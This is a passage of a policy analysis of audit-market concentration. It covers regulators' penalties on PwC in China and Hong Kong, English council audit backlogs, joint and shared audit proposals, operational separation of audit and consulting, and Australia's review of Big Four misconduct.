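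State-owned companies had fewer practical choices than there were firms. The authorities had told them to be "extremely cautious" about hiring an auditor that had received a penalty in the previous three years. In March 2023 the authorities had fined Deloitte 211.9 million yuan and suspended its Beijing branch for three months over its audit of Huarong, a state-backed asset manager. A company that followed the advice strictly would have been left with EY and KPMG. Some, including China Railway, chose Deloitte anyway.

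PwC's business did not recover when the suspension ended in March 2025. The insurer AIA and the sportswear company Li Ning later left the firm, according to Accounting Today's *PwC troubles in China deepen*. In April 2026, shareholders of the company that runs Hong Kong's stock exchange voted to replace PwC with KPMG, as Caixin's *HKEX Shareholders Back KPMG as Auditor, Ousting PwC After Evergrande Fallout* (2026) reports.

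The most detailed figures on PwC's position come from an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *PwC's Evergrande Crisis Deepens With Record Hong Kong Settlement and Criminal Probes* (2026), so they need some caution. According to the digest, PwC has fewer than 30 mainland-listed clients and about 13,000 staff in China, down from more than 20,000, and it cannot work for state-owned companies until about March 2028. A six-month suspension has thus shut PwC out of a large part of the market for several years, although the firm is still in business.

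### Are the firms too few to punish?

China's treatment of PwC is the strongest evidence that regulators are willing to punish a large audit firm. The penalty came to about 5.6 per cent of the firm's 2022 revenue. By comparison, the British fines that the Competition and Markets Authority examined in 2019 were less than 0.5 per cent of the fined firms' annual revenue.

A group of academics had told the authority that British regulators would be lenient with the firms for fear of driving one out of business. The authority found no evidence that this fear had kept the FRC from considering larger fines. The FRC said it did not feel constrained, and thought that a lawsuit or a general loss of confidence was more likely to destroy a firm than a penalty. Looking for such evidence is a fairly weak test, because an official who worries about losing a firm may never propose a larger fine.

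Deloitte and KPMG denied that the fines were small. They said that fines in Britain tended to be higher than anywhere else and should be compared with the profits of the audit practice, which were about £50 million at Deloitte in 2018. PwC's £6.5 million fine over its audit of BHS would have been 13 per cent of Deloitte's figure, enough for the partners to notice but not enough to threaten the firm. The largest fine by the American audit regulator between January 2017 and the authority's study was $1.5 million. But the same four firms dominate the American market, so low fines there do not show that British regulators felt free to impose larger ones.

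If scarcity protects the largest firms, we would expect smaller ones to receive harsher penalties for similar offences, and the authority's figures are consistent with this. Recent fines on the Big Four were 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of their British audit fees. Grant Thornton paid 1.8 per cent in one case and 2.5 per cent in another for breaking independence rules, though nobody suggested that the audits themselves had failed. However, these are only two cases, and a given fine takes a larger share of a small firm's income. The FRC has since imposed larger fines on the Big Four. The £21 million that KPMG paid over Carillion was about 0.7 per cent of its annual revenue in Britain.

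China could also be tougher than Britain because it relied less on the Big Four, which audited only 12 per cent of the companies listed in Shanghai and 5 per cent of those in Shenzhen in March 2024. In May 2026 the country had 102 firms registered to audit listed companies, according to Golden's *Rankings report*. Most of the companies that left PwC still went to the rest of the Big Four, so the domestic firms were not a full substitute. But because domestic firms audited most listed companies, a ban on PwC would leave most of the stock market unaffected. In Britain, where the Big Four audit most large listed companies, a six-month suspension would disrupt far more of the market.

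Hong Kong is closer to Britain in this respect. PwC once audited more than 30 per cent of listed companies there worth over HK$50 billion. In April 2026 the AFRC fined it HK$300 million and barred it for six months from taking on new audit clients that were listed companies or other public interest entities. PwC could keep all its existing clients, including any that went public during the ban. In a separate agreement with the securities regulator, PwC set aside HK$1 billion to compensate Evergrande's minority shareholders, without admitting liability.

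The ban on new clients looks designed for a market that could not easily manage without PwC. The AFRC does not mention this in explaining its decision. It cites the seriousness of the misconduct, PwC's disciplinary history and the improvements the firm had already made. The AFRC had never before restricted an auditor of public interest entities in this way, so there is no earlier case to compare. The ban also left companies that PwC did not already audit with one fewer large firm to consider when looking for a new auditor.

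Scarcity therefore seems more likely to change the kind of penalty a firm faces than to prevent one. Regulators can fine a firm, close a branch, ban individual partners or stop the firm from taking new clients without leaving hundreds of companies in search of an auditor. It is much less clear that Britain or the United States would shut down one of the Big Four. The firms may doubt it too, which would give them less reason to worry about their worst audits.

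A judge who decides what an auditor owes has no duty to make sure that enough audit firms survive. In 2002 the insurer Equitable Life sued EY for more than £2 billion, which EY's insurance could not have covered. EY told the Competition and Markets Authority that recruiting, especially of partners, was extremely difficult until Equitable dropped the claim in 2005.

Evergrande's liquidators are bringing a multibillion-dollar claim over the audits. In August 2026 a Hong Kong court refused to remove PwC's international company from the case (Liu and Luo, 2026, *PwC International Can't Exit Evergrande Case, HK Court Rules*). The liquidators have also challenged the compensation agreement, which they say leaves creditors HK$1 billion worse off (Yiu, 2026, *China Evergrande liquidators seek judicial review of SFC agreement with PwC HK*). An audit network can replace a national firm that fails,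 as PwC did in Japan, because its national firms are separate businesses. A judgment against the international company could make that separation less useful.

### When councils cannot get an audit

Auditors can become scarce even if no firm fails. Local authorities in England, such as councils, police forces and fire services, must publish audited accounts every year. Until 2015 a public body, the Audit Commission, appointed their auditors. A company called Public Sector Audit Appointments now hires private firms for nearly all of the roughly 470 authorities. Almost every authority has therefore had an auditor continuously, but many went years without a finished audit.

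Auditors met the deadline for 57 per cent of accounts for the 2018/19 financial year, 45 per cent for 2019/20, 9 per cent for 2020/21 and 1 per cent for 2022/23. The government moved the deadline several times, so the years are not strictly comparable, but those changes do not explain a fall of that size. By the end of September 2023, 918 audits were overdue, about two per authority.

Low fees were one cause. The Audit Commission and its successor had used large contracts to push prices down, and firms could earn more from other work. The job also grew after Carillion collapsed, because the FRC pressed firms to do more checking, which at a council can mean testing the value of roads, schools and pension funds. Few accountants specialise in this, and only some partners are authorised to sign the audits.

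The authorities also contributed to the delays. Many had cut their finance departments and produced late or poor accounts, and the pandemic made this worse. When auditors finished one year's work late, they had to start the next year's late too. BDO and Deloitte dropped out of the main contracts when a new round began in 2023. Basic fees rose by about 150 per cent in that round, but only six firms were left doing the work.

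To clear the backlog, the government gave auditors until 13 December 2024 to finish auditing all accounts up to 2022/23, and set later deadlines for the following years. Auditors who had not done enough work by the deadline to give an opinion had to issue a disclaimer saying so. They closed hundreds of audits this way. The number of overdue audits fell sharply, but readers of the accounts with disclaimers know little more than before about whether the figures are right.

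A disclaimer also affects later audits. Suppose a council reports reserves of £50 million at the end of 2022/23 and £45 million a year later, and its auditor has checked only the second year's income and spending. The auditor may be satisfied that the council spent £5 million more than it received, but still cannot tell whether it started with £50 million or £30 million. Auditors have to go back over the missing years or find enough other evidence for the balances, which can take several years. In November 2024 the head of the National Audit Office also declined to give an opinion on the 2022/23 accounts for the whole public sector, largely because so many councils had supplied unaudited figures or none.

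The government introduced legislation in July 2025 to create a Local Audit Office, which would appoint auditors, manage their contracts and oversee the quality of their work, tasks that several bodies had shared. Ministers have also supported using some public-sector auditors alongside the private firms. These changes should make it easier to notice a shortage early and to set fees that firms will accept, but they will not produce experienced auditors quickly, because an accountant takes about three years to qualify and longer to learn how to audit a council.

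## Attempts to bring more firms into large audits

Smaller firms lack experience of auditing large listed companies when they bid for that work. They could gain it by doing part of such an audit alongside one of the Big Four. For decades, France has required large companies to have two auditors, and the British government planned a weaker version for several years.

### How two firms share one audit

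In a joint audit, a company appoints two firms, which sign a single report on its accounts. They first agree on how to divide the fieldwork, for example by country or line of business. Suppose a retailer has shops in Britain and Spain and lends money to its customers. One firm might check the British shops while the other checks the Spanish shops and the loans. Both look at anything that is very large or depends heavily on judgement, such as whether the retailer can stay in business. Each firm also reviews the other's work before it signs. In France, the two firms regularly swap parts of the work, so over the years each gets to know the whole company.

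In a joint audit, neither firm can overrule the other. Under the British Companies Act, joint auditors must state in their report whether they agree and, if not, why. A finance director who persuades only one of them to accept a doubtful figure therefore risks a public disagreement between the auditors.

The firms also share liability. Suppose both negligently miss the same fraud, which costs the company £100 million. The company can sue either firm for the whole amount, and a court can then divide the loss between them according to blame, say £60 million and £40 million. If the second firm can pay only £10 million, the first may have to pay the other £90 million. A firm that could not have detected its partner's mistake owes nothing. The Competition and Markets Authority thought shared liability gave each firm a strong reason to check the other's work properly.

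A shared audit is a weaker arrangement in which the smaller firm audits some of the company's subsidiaries and passes its results to the main auditor. Only the main auditor signs the report and bears the liability.

### Joint audits in France and Denmark

By 2019 the French requirement for two auditors was about 50 years old. It does not require either to be a smaller firm, but EY told the Competition and Markets Authority that only 44 per cent of the companies in the SBF 120, an index of large French companies, had two Big Four auditors. The other 56 per cent, about 67 companies, had at least one smaller firm, which often did around 40 per cent of the work. In Britain at the time, the Big Four audited 97 per cent of the FTSE 350.

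Most of those French companies used the same smaller firm, Mazars (now Forvis Mazars). The authority counted 18 of the 67 that had appointed a firm other than Mazars or the Big Four, so Mazars must have audited nearly 50. Mazars grew strongly after 2011, when the French regulator began to insist on a balanced division of the work. But it is a French firm, so its success at home may not be entirely due to the law.

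Joint audits offset the extra choice that a fifth large firm provides, because each company uses two firms at once. If a company considers only five firms and has to replace one of its two auditors while the other stays on, it has three candidates. A British company that has a single auditor and considers only the Big Four also has three candidates when it has to rotate. With joint audits and only four large firms, it would have two.

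The evidence on the cost of joint audits is imprecise. Academic studies suggest that they cost 25 to 50 per cent more than single audits. The data company Audit Analytics compared companies of similar rank in the SBF 120 and FTSE 100, and found that the French ones paid 0 to 28 per cent more in fees relative to revenue. Fees in the two countries could differ for other reasons, such as accountants' pay. The authority examined a sample of British audit plans and found that planning and finalisation, the stages that two firms would mostly duplicate, made up 5 to 10 per cent of the work. It treated this as a lower bound on the extra cost, since senior staff would do much of the duplicated work.

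Studies of audit quality have conflicting findings, and the authority drew no firm conclusion from them. Researchers studying the effects of the French rule have no comparable group of large French companies with one auditor, so they have to compare France with other countries, whose laws and companies differ in many other ways.

The authority also spoke to finance directors and audit committee chairs at large French companies, who almost unanimously denied that joint audits were worse or much more expensive. They know the system better than its British critics, but many have presumably never worked with any other. An EY partner in France who had done both joint and single-firm audits told a group of British audit committee chairs that there was no difference in quality. This is evidence that joint audits neither harm nor improve audit quality.

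Denmark abandoned its own requirement for a second auditor on the grounds that the costs were unnecessarily high and the benefits not tangible. Yet Lesage, Ratzinger and Kettunen, in a paper the authority quotes, concluded that the Danish case showed no higher costs. Denmark had never required a balanced division of work between the two auditors. A second auditor that does very little adds little to the cost of an audit or the scrutiny of the accounts, so the Danish result may not apply to a system like the French one.

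### The British proposal of 2019

In April 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended that most FTSE 350 companies should have joint auditors, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. Without that condition, it expected audit committees simply to appoint two Big Four firms. Each auditor would normally receive at least 30 per cent of the fee, and the authority hoped for something closer to an equal split. It proposed several exemptions:

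- roughly the 50 largest and most complex companies, because even BDO and Grant Thornton said they could not yet take on half of such an audit;
- investment trusts and companies simple enough not to need group accounts (the largest investment company paid only £44,000 for its audit);
- any company that appointed a challenger as its only auditor;
- companies in exceptional difficulty, such as one that no challenger was able to audit.

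The authority had earlier suggested that the largest companies could appoint two Big Four firms. It dropped the idea because such a company would have only the other two to choose from when its auditors had to rotate. It suggested instead that the regulator could send another firm to peer-review these companies' audits while they were in progress and report only to the regulator.

The main alternative was a cap on the Big Four's market share, which would reserve some audits for challengers.

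| Arrangement | What the challenger does | Does it sign the report? | Who chooses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint audit | At least 30% of the work, measured by fee | Yes, with the other auditor | The company |
| Shared audit | Some subsidiaries | No | The company |
| Market share cap | The whole audit | Yes, alone | The company, from challengers only |
| Peer review | Checks the auditor's work | No | The regulator |

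Companies would switch to joint audits at their next tender, so the change would take up to ten years. The authority calculated that challengers could handle the work without increasing their audit income by more than 5 to 10 per cent in any year, and would eventually earn at least 10 to 12 per cent of FTSE 350 audit fees. In 2024 they earned 2 per cent, or £27 million. A share of 10 to 12 per cent would have been worth about £137 million to £164 million that year.

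### Objections and replies

Most of the Big Four said joint audits could harm quality. Both firms might miss an error because neither had examined the whole company, and managers might play one auditor off against the other. The smaller firm might also rely on the larger one to do the careful work because it had less to lose from a scandal. The Competition and Markets Authority replied that both firms would review the whole audit and could be liable for errors they should have caught in each other's work. It added that all four firms carry out joint audits in France and that none had called its French work substandard.

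Many companies said the challengers were too small. Deloitte thought it impractical for them to grow enough, and proposed shared audits combined with a market share cap. KPMG also preferred a cap. The authority pointed out that this was contradictory, because a firm that is not ready to do half of a company's audit cannot be ready to do all of it. A cap could work quickly only if it covered fewer companies or mainly the simplest ones. It would also let the Big Four keep their most profitable clients and give up the riskiest.

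The challengers' growth since then suggests that the authority's forecast was plausible. In 2024, audit income grew by 13 per cent at Forvis Mazars and 12 per cent at Grant Thornton, according to the FRC. But some of that growth came from higher fees rather than more work, and BDO still does poorly in inspections.

Liability was harder to settle. PwC could not envisage doing joint audits without a limit on its liability, because a large firm could have to pay a smaller partner's share. The authority answered that the same liability rule had not hampered joint audits in France, and that British companies can already agree to limit an auditor's liability if their shareholders approve. But such agreements are extremely rare, so a firm could hardly count on getting one.

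Among the challengers, Mazars, RSM and Grant Thornton broadly supported the plan, but BDO preferred a cap because it thought the plan could lock challengers into the role of junior partner. As one of the two largest challengers, BDO was also among those best placed to win whole audits under a cap.

### From joint audits to no bill

The business department, then called BEIS, consulted on the plan between July and September 2019. Most respondents opposed joint audits, according to BEIS's *Market Study on Statutory Audit Services* (2021). They expected duplicated work and unclear accountability, and many pointed out that the estimate of 25 to 50 per cent left out the time a company's staff would spend dealing with two auditors. Respondents were evenly split on whether the plan would increase competition. Some thought it could reduce choice, because more firms would have a conflict of interest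 at the next tender.

In March 2021 the government proposed a "managed shared audit", which it called the core of its plan for the FTSE 350 audit market, in a passage quoted by the shareholders' association UKSA (2026). Mazars' *Managed shared audit in the FTSE350* explains that a challenger firm would audit a "meaningful proportion" of each company, mainly whole subsidiaries. PKF's *Audit and corporate governance reforms* gives that proportion as at least 10 per cent and preferably nearer 30, measured by fees, revenue, profits or assets. A company could avoid the requirement by appointing a challenger as its only auditor.

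The Competition and Markets Authority had rejected shared audits two years earlier. It expected that the challenger firm would see only its own part of the company and would not learn to handle the difficult judgements, and that audit committees would still see the challenger as the lesser firm. In its response to the new plan, the authority urged ministers to be ambitious about shared audits.

The UK government confirmed its plan for shared audits in May 2022, after more than 600 responses to its wider package, according to its *Restoring trust in audit and corporate governance*. It left the exact share to a new regulator, which was never created. Forvis Mazars praised ministers for keeping shared audits "in the face of much lobbying to remove them" in *Our views on Government’s response to consultation on White Paper*. But the Conservative government shelved the legislation in November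 2023, according to City AM's *IoD boss joins criticism of Peter Kyle’s U-turn on Audit reform*.

The Labour government promised a draft bill, but by September 2025 it had dropped shared audits and the market share cap, and four months later it dropped the rest of the reform. ICAEW's *Government letter reveals audit reform intentions* (2025) notes that ICAEW and the larger audit firms had cautiously supported both measures, while companies had shown little enthusiasm. UK Finance's *Proportional audit reporting and governance regimes* shows that finance trade bodies had asked the government to abandon shared audits.

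On 19 January 2026 the minister responsible, Blair McDougall, told the chair of the House of Commons business committee that the government would not even consult on an audit reform bill. He gave three reasons (McDougall, 2026, *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*). First, the government's priority was economic growth and less administration, and some of the reforms would have raised companies' costs. Second, the need for reform was "less pressing than it was" because audits and their regulation had improved since Carillion collapsed. Third, Parliament was short of time. He still intended to give the FRC a proper basis in law when time allowed.

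The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that calling reform less pressing would not make the risks disappear (Board Agenda, *Ditching audit reform risks UK reputation*, 2026). The authority had proposed joint audits mainly to increase choice and make the market better able to survive the loss of a firm. McDougall was right that inspection results had improved, at least at the Big Four, but better audits by the same four firms do not achieve either aim.

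The delay mattered even before the government gave up, because the authority's plan relied on tenders to bring in second auditors. An unusually large number of FTSE 350 companies had to hold a tender by 2023, since rotation rules had put many of them on the same timetable. A company that chose a single auditor in 2023 may not hold another tender until 2033, so a law passed now would take longer to have much effect.

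### Rotation as a remedy

Britain kept compulsory tenders and rotation. Rotation reduces the number of bidders by one, but it also gives every large company a chance to consider a smaller firm and brings in a new auditor when managers may have grown comfortable with the old one.

Few companies have used compulsory tenders to leave the Big Four, so rotation seems mostly to have moved work between large firms. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2019 that the tenders had not reduced concentration in FTSE 350 audits. Challengers' share of these audits has more than doubled from 6 per cent in 2020, according to the FRC, but the companies that changed auditor in 2024 all stayed within the Big Four.

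There is less evidence on audit quality. The authority had heard of no particular problems at companies that had just changed auditor, even though the new team usually starts without anyone from the old one. This slightly eases the concern that new auditors miss things because they do not know the business, but it does not show that they find more than the old auditor would. British inspection results have improved since 2018, but the FRC was also putting more pressure on the firms, so changes of auditor may not be the cause.

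Gerakos and Syverson estimated that rotation would leave American companies worse off by an amount equal to between about a fifth and a third of their audit fees at the time, though most of that reflects losing an auditor they preferred. In Britain, rotation seems to have been less of a practical burden than critics predicted. The authority said there was general agreement that the market had coped better than expected.

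The House of Commons business committee wanted to go further and give auditors a single seven-year term, which a company could end early only in exceptional circumstances. An audit partner could then challenge the finance director without worrying about losing the audit. The authority thought more frequent tenders would help challenger firms only if a shortage of tenders was holding them back, and its modelling suggested that they were limited mainly by how fast they could grow. It left the regulator to consider how more frequent tenders would affect auditors' familiarity with their clients.

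### Helping smaller firms grow

There is no law to bring challenger firms into large audits, so the FRC is trying to help them compete for the work. It has no specific powers over competition, so its programme for smaller firms, called Scalebox, is voluntary. In September 2025 it announced a scheme inviting smaller auditors of public interest entities to improve their systems of quality management, the procedures by which a firm accepts clients, trains staff and reviews its work. Firms that commit to investing in these systems may face less formal inspection and supervision in 2026 and 2027, and lighter registration requirements.

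Fewer inspections should free senior staff at firms that have few to spare. But these firms' audits have done worst in inspections. The FRC already examines few of their audits, so examining even fewer would make it harder to tell whether they were improving. It could also make it harder for a firm to win large clients, because an audit committee that doubts the firm would have less independent evidence about its work.

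The 2019 study listed other measures that firms and others had proposed, such as a fund to cover the cost of bidding, access to the Big Four's audit technology and shorter notice periods for their partners. The Competition and Markets Authority suggested that the regulator consider limiting notice periods to six months, so that challengers could hire experienced people sooner. Another proposal was to let outside investors own audit firms. Ministers had planned to consult on the rule that qualified auditors must hold most of the votes in a firm, but cancelled that consultation with the rest.

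India is trying to create larger domestic firms through mergers. Business Today reports that the country had 100,138 registered firms of chartered accountants in October 2025, of which 2,129 had six or more partners. Only ten had more than 50 partners in 2022. The accountants' institute revised its merger rules in 2024 and approved around 1,000 mergers between February and August 2026.

If each merger joined two firms, the total number of firms would fall by only about 1 per cent, and merging two three-partner firms would create a firm with only six partners. The Big Four also grew through mergers, but they combined firms that already had large international clients. In the 2025/26 financial year, 649 Indian firms audited just one listed company each, while 25 audited ten or more. The Big Four's combined revenue in India, much of it from consulting, grew by about a third in two years.

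Mergers give a small firm more partners but not necessarily the capital to train specialists and buy software. Indian law bars accounting firms from raising money from outside investors, and the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India is preparing amendments that could change this. The institute also tried to make Indian firms disclose their financial ties to global networks, but suspended those rules in July 2026 after the networks objected and the government questioned the institute's powers.

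### What a second auditor adds

A joint audit increases the number of firms checking a particular company, which mergers and lighter inspection do not. Managers who want to report a doubtful figure then have to persuade two firms. Suppose each firm would give in to pressure in one such case out of five. If the firms decided independently, both would give in once in 25 cases. But if the same pressure always affected both, they would give in once in five, as often as a single auditor.

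Joint auditors have some of the same reasons as a sole auditor to give in to management. The company's audit committee picks both firms, the company pays them, and both want to keep the audit. The Competition Commission decided against joint audits in 2013 partly because they did not by themselves stop auditors from responding to the interests of executives. Several people with experience of joint audits told the Competition and Markets Authority that two auditors were better placed to challenge management together. This seems plausible when both firms are secure, because neither has to object alone.

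A rule meant to bring challengers into large audits alongside a Big Four firm may leave the challenger more dependent on the client than its partner is. Thirty per cent of a £4 million audit fee is £1.2 million, twice what a challenger earns from its average FTSE 350 client, and a firm that has just won its first large company will want to keep it as a reference for the next tender. The Big Four firm would earn less from that company than it does as sole auditor, so it would have less to lose by objecting.

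The limits on selling other services to the company would also apply to both auditors, but either could go back to selling them after rotating off. If both tested the retailer's loans with the same flawed credit data, the second signature would add no assurance about those loans. The peer reviewer was the only checker in the 2019 plan that would have been appointed by someone other than the company, and it would not have signed anything.

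## Attempts to change whom the auditor works for

A second auditor works for the same client as the first, so other remedies try to change what an audit partner gains by pleasing a company's managers, without changing the number of audit firms. The mildest keeps audit and consulting profits separate within one firm. A stronger one splits audit and consulting into separate firms, and the strongest stops the company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

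### Separate profits inside one firm

Under operational separation, a firm keeps its consulting business but runs its audit practice separately. The Competition and Markets Authority recommended this for the Big Four in 2019. Each audit practice would have its own chief executive and publish its own profit and loss account. Its board, with a majority of independent non-executives, would decide audit partners' pay and promotion. Most importantly, the two sides of the firm could not share profits, so audit partners together could earn no more than the audit practice made.

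Suppose a firm has 200 audit partners and 400 consulting partners, and makes a profit of £100 million from audits and £400 million from consulting. If all the partners share one pool equally, each gets about £833,000. With separate pools, each audit partner gets £500,000 and each consulting partner £1 million. Another £60 million of consulting profit would give each audit partner an extra £100,000 under the shared pool, but nothing under separate pools.

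A firm could get around this by adjusting its internal prices. Auditors need tax and valuation specialists, most of whom work on the consulting side. If their time is worth £5 million and the audit practice pays £3 million for it, the consultants have in effect given the auditors £2 million. The authority wanted a regulator to check these prices, though it thought the audit and consulting partners would also keep them fair by bargaining.

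It also hoped that separation would produce more bids for audits. If a firm had to give up consulting work to take an audit, its audit partners would now gain from winning and only its consultants would lose. But one management still runs the whole firm and can side with the consultants. Conflict-of-interest rules also still treat the two practices as one firm, so separation alone does not make any more firms eligible.

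Many firms and companies objected that the change would be costly and that nobody had shown consulting harmed the culture of audit. Meckfessel and Sellers (2017) provide some American evidence on the second point. They found lower audit quality where other services were more important to a Big Four firm. This is a correlation, and consulting grew while these firms were changing in many other ways.

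### What the British firms adopted

The FRC published its principles for operational separation in July 2020. It wanted audit practices that did not depend on "persistent cross subsidy from the rest of the firm" (FRC, 2020). CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026) describes the main requirements: independent non-executives chair and form a majority of each audit board, at least 75 per cent of the practice's revenue comes from audit work, and partners get no reward for sales passed to the rest of the firm.

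The rule on profits is looser than the one the authority recommended. It forbids only a "material, structural" subsidy that persists, so consulting profits can still cover an exceptional loss in the audit practice. Some flexibility seems reasonable, since regulators may base a fine for a bad audit on the whole firm's revenue. But the rule leaves the firms and the FRC to argue about when a subsidy becomes structural.

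The firms submitted their plans by October 2020 and completed the change four years later, although the authority had thought 12 to 18 months might be enough. The separation was voluntary. The FRC planned to seek backstop powers through the audit reform bill (*Operational Separation*, 2024), and ministers planned a reserve power to order a full split. Both plans ended when the government dropped the bill in January 2026, so the FRC has no specific power to stop a firm from reversing the separation.

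In July 2026 the FRC judged all four firms "materially compliant" for their financial years ended in 2025. It fully assessed two of them, while the other two attested to their own compliance, under a trial system in which each firm has a full review every other year. The FRC credits separation with a clearer focus on audit culture and better audits.

The people CPIA interviewed at the firms also thought it had helped. Non-executives said the new boards were the first to concentrate solely on audit, and that the separate accounts had shown that good audits were a viable business. In some firms the audit practice was doing better than the rest of the firm. But some of the non-executives warned against overstating their influence, because the executives still run the practice. Everyone interviewed had some stake in the arrangement's success.

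Inspection results have improved since 2020, but it is hard to say how much separation contributed. The Big Four all separated on roughly the same timetable, while the FRC was supervising them more closely, a new quality management standard was taking effect and the firms were spending heavily on their audits. Sarah Rapson, then the FRC's head of supervision, said wider regulatory improvements had underpinned the progress, according to The Accountant. CPIA also found it difficult to attribute the improvement to any one policy. The audit boards probably did some good, but the evidence would look much the same if the separate profit pools had achieved nothing.

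### EY's plan to split in two

In May 2022 journalists reported that EY was considering a much more thorough separation, into an audit firm and a consulting company with different owners and brands. The main motive was commercial. EY audited Alphabet, Amazon and Salesforce, so the American rule on business relationships barred its consultants from partnering with those companies to sell their products, which rival consultants could do. EY's leaders thought the consulting business would grow much faster without such limits.

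The consulting company would raise money by borrowing and by selling some of its shares on the stock market. Much of that money would go to the audit partners to compensate them for giving up their share of future consulting profits, while the consulting partners would receive shares. The audit firm would keep some tax and other specialists to help with audits.

The plan also offered companies more choice of auditor. The Competition and Markets Authority had rejected a full split limited to Britain because most conflict rules apply to the whole international network. EY's split was meant to be international, so it might have avoided this problem.

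In the earlier example of three candidates that each have a 0.3 probability of a conflict, fewer than two can bid in 21.6 per cent of tenders. If EY is one of the three and never has a conflict, there are too few bidders only when both of the others have one, which happens in 0.3², or 9 per cent. (In practice the specialists who stayed with the auditors would have caused a few conflicts.)

A full split would leave the auditor with no consulting work to protect, but it has a drawback for independence. An audit-only firm depends more on each client, so it has more reason to fear losing an audit. For a firm with revenue of £3 billion, a fifth of it from audits, a £42 million fee (the average for the ten largest FTSE 350 audits) would rise from 1.4 per cent of income to 7 per cent after the split. That is not far below the 10 per cent limit for a listed client.

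EY's leaders agreed in September 2022 to put the plan to partners in each country, but the votes never took place. The American firm, the largest in the network, could not agree on how to divide the tax practice. Its auditors wanted to keep enough tax specialists for complicated audits, while the consulting company needed the revenue those specialists brought in to attract investors. In April 2023 the American leaders decided not to go ahead, and EY abandoned the plan after reportedly spending about $600 million on it.

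The network had no owner who could overrule the American firm, because each national firm belongs to its own partners. The partners were selling part of their own business, so they had to agree on its price as well as on whether the split was a good idea. A government could order a split without settling the price first, but only for firms in its own country. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2022 that Deloitte was also considering a separation, but Deloitte immediately denied the report.

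### What KPMG staff in Australia allegedly did

The Australian government is considering whether to force a split. Its interest began in 2023, when it emerged that PwC had shared confidential details of government tax policy to win clients. Parliamentary inquiries followed, but in its February 2026 response the government "noted" 30 of the recommendations in one group, without accepting or rejecting them (Australian Government, 2026).

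A month later Deborah O'Neill, a senator from the governing Labor Party, made public a whistleblower's allegations that KPMG had used audit clients' confidential information in bids for work with other companies. Accounting Times, citing O'Neill, describes a finding that a senior director mishandled such information while KPMG was competing for a contract with Westpac, a bank.

KPMG had investigated the complaint internally, and an outside legal review supported its conclusions. The whistleblower objected and went to independent members of the board. A board committee then hired the law firm Allens to investigate again, with new evidence and a wider scope, according to KPMG's account republished by Caproasia.

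Several senior people have since left KPMG. Andrew Yates, its former chief executive, said he had "taken accountability for the things that did not go right" (The Business Times, *KPMG Australia spars with lawmakers amid probe into scandal*, 2026). In July KPMG dismissed a partner and stopped taking new work from state governments (Accounting Today, *KPMG stops new Australia state government work, sacks partner*, 2026). Eileen Hoggett, the former chief operating officer, disputes her treatment and called her expulsion "unprecedented", and members of a parliamentary committee asked why the penalties for former partners had varied so much (Santhebennur, *‘Naughtiest kid in the class’*, 2026).

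The resignations and dismissals suggest KPMG accepts that something went wrong, but they don't prove every allegation. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, is still investigating the conduct of KPMG's audit partners, the firm's treatment of the whistleblower and whether the firm made misleading statements.

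### Thirty-five complaints

In July 2026 ASIC also began a review of how all four firms had dealt with internal complaints since July 2023. It published the results on 25 November. The firms had recorded 3,215 complaints, and ASIC examined 558 that related to audit. It found that 35 of these, about 6 per cent, raised questions about the conduct of a statutory audit or the misuse of audit clients' information, according to The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* (2026).

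The most common concern was that staff had falsified audit work, documented it inaccurately or recorded it without adequate evidence. Some complainants said their superiors had told them to ignore or hide problems they had found. These are suspected cases, and ASIC is considering enforcement action over some of them. HeadTopics' *ASIC Finds 35 Serious Misconduct Allegations at Big Four Audit Firms*, a news digest compiled partly by AI, adds that the firms had substantiated some of the allegations themselves and sacked or replaced staff, and that ASIC did not reach findings about everyone the complaints mentioned.

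ASIC found that the firms had investigated several concerns about audit quality as workplace disputes. It also found that most firms had been "protracted and legalistic" when it asked for documents, and had withheld or redacted material and missed deadlines. PwC replied that audit quality was its highest priority and that it took complaints seriously. The other three firms did not immediately respond to Reuters, though HeadTopics reports that KPMG was considering how to use the findings to improve its handling of complaints.

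Thirty-five complaints in three years cannot show how common misconduct is, since some may be wrong and staff who saw something worse may have kept quiet. It is more worrying that the firms treated warnings about audits as personnel matters, because a firm that does so will not find out how many of its audits have the same fault.

### Break-up, size caps and rotation in Australia

The Australian Treasury published its options at the start of July. Jha (2026), in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*, lists the main ones:

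- structural separation, which would split audit from consulting altogether;
- a ban on selling audit and non-audit services to the same client, which the Treasury calls operational separation, although the British version does not include such a ban;
- a lower limit on the number of partners in an accounting partnership, perhaps 400 instead of 1,000, as for law firms;
- a change of audit firm at least every 20 years.

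Another option is to give ASIC power over audit firms. The firms are partnerships under state law, and ASIC can act only against individual company auditors. ASIC commissioner Kate O'Rourke said the complaints strengthened the case for licensing audit firms.

EY's regional chief executive, David Larocca, supported many of the options, while Deloitte and PwC welcomed the consultation more generally. BDO (2026), a challenger firm, favoured proportionate extra regulation and thought it wrong that large partnerships were mostly unregulated. According to Shepparton News (2026), the Treasury acknowledged that stopping audit firms from selling other services could increase confidence in audits but also reduce their quality. The consultation closed on 12 August, and in late November the government was still considering the options.

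Shepparton News also suggests that a ban on other services would prevent a repeat of the KPMG affair, but this seems doubtful because Jha describes the allegation as misuse of confidential information in bids for audit work. An audit-only firm would have at least as much reason to want new audits, and compulsory rotation would create more tenders where it could misuse such information. Licensing would address the alleged misconduct more directly, since ASIC could then act against a firm that failed to protect its clients' information.

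The cap on partners is the only option that might increase the number of large firms. A firm with 800 partners could divide into two, each with its own auditors and consultants. When the Competition and Markets Authority considered splitting firms this way in 2019, it found that only one of the two could stay in the existing international network. The other would be unable to audit a multinational until it had found or built a new one. A firm could also meet the cap by making fewer people partners, or by dropping its least profitable audits. That would be unfortunate in a country where the Big Four audited 96 per cent of the 200 largest companies in 2022.

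### The trial in Gujarat

Even a fully separate audit firm needs the company's managers and audit committee to like it. The best evidence on removing that dependence comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomized trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial western state.

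Since 1996 Gujarat had required many factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited the plant, measured what came out of its chimneys and waste pipes, and sent a report to the regulator. As in company audits, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

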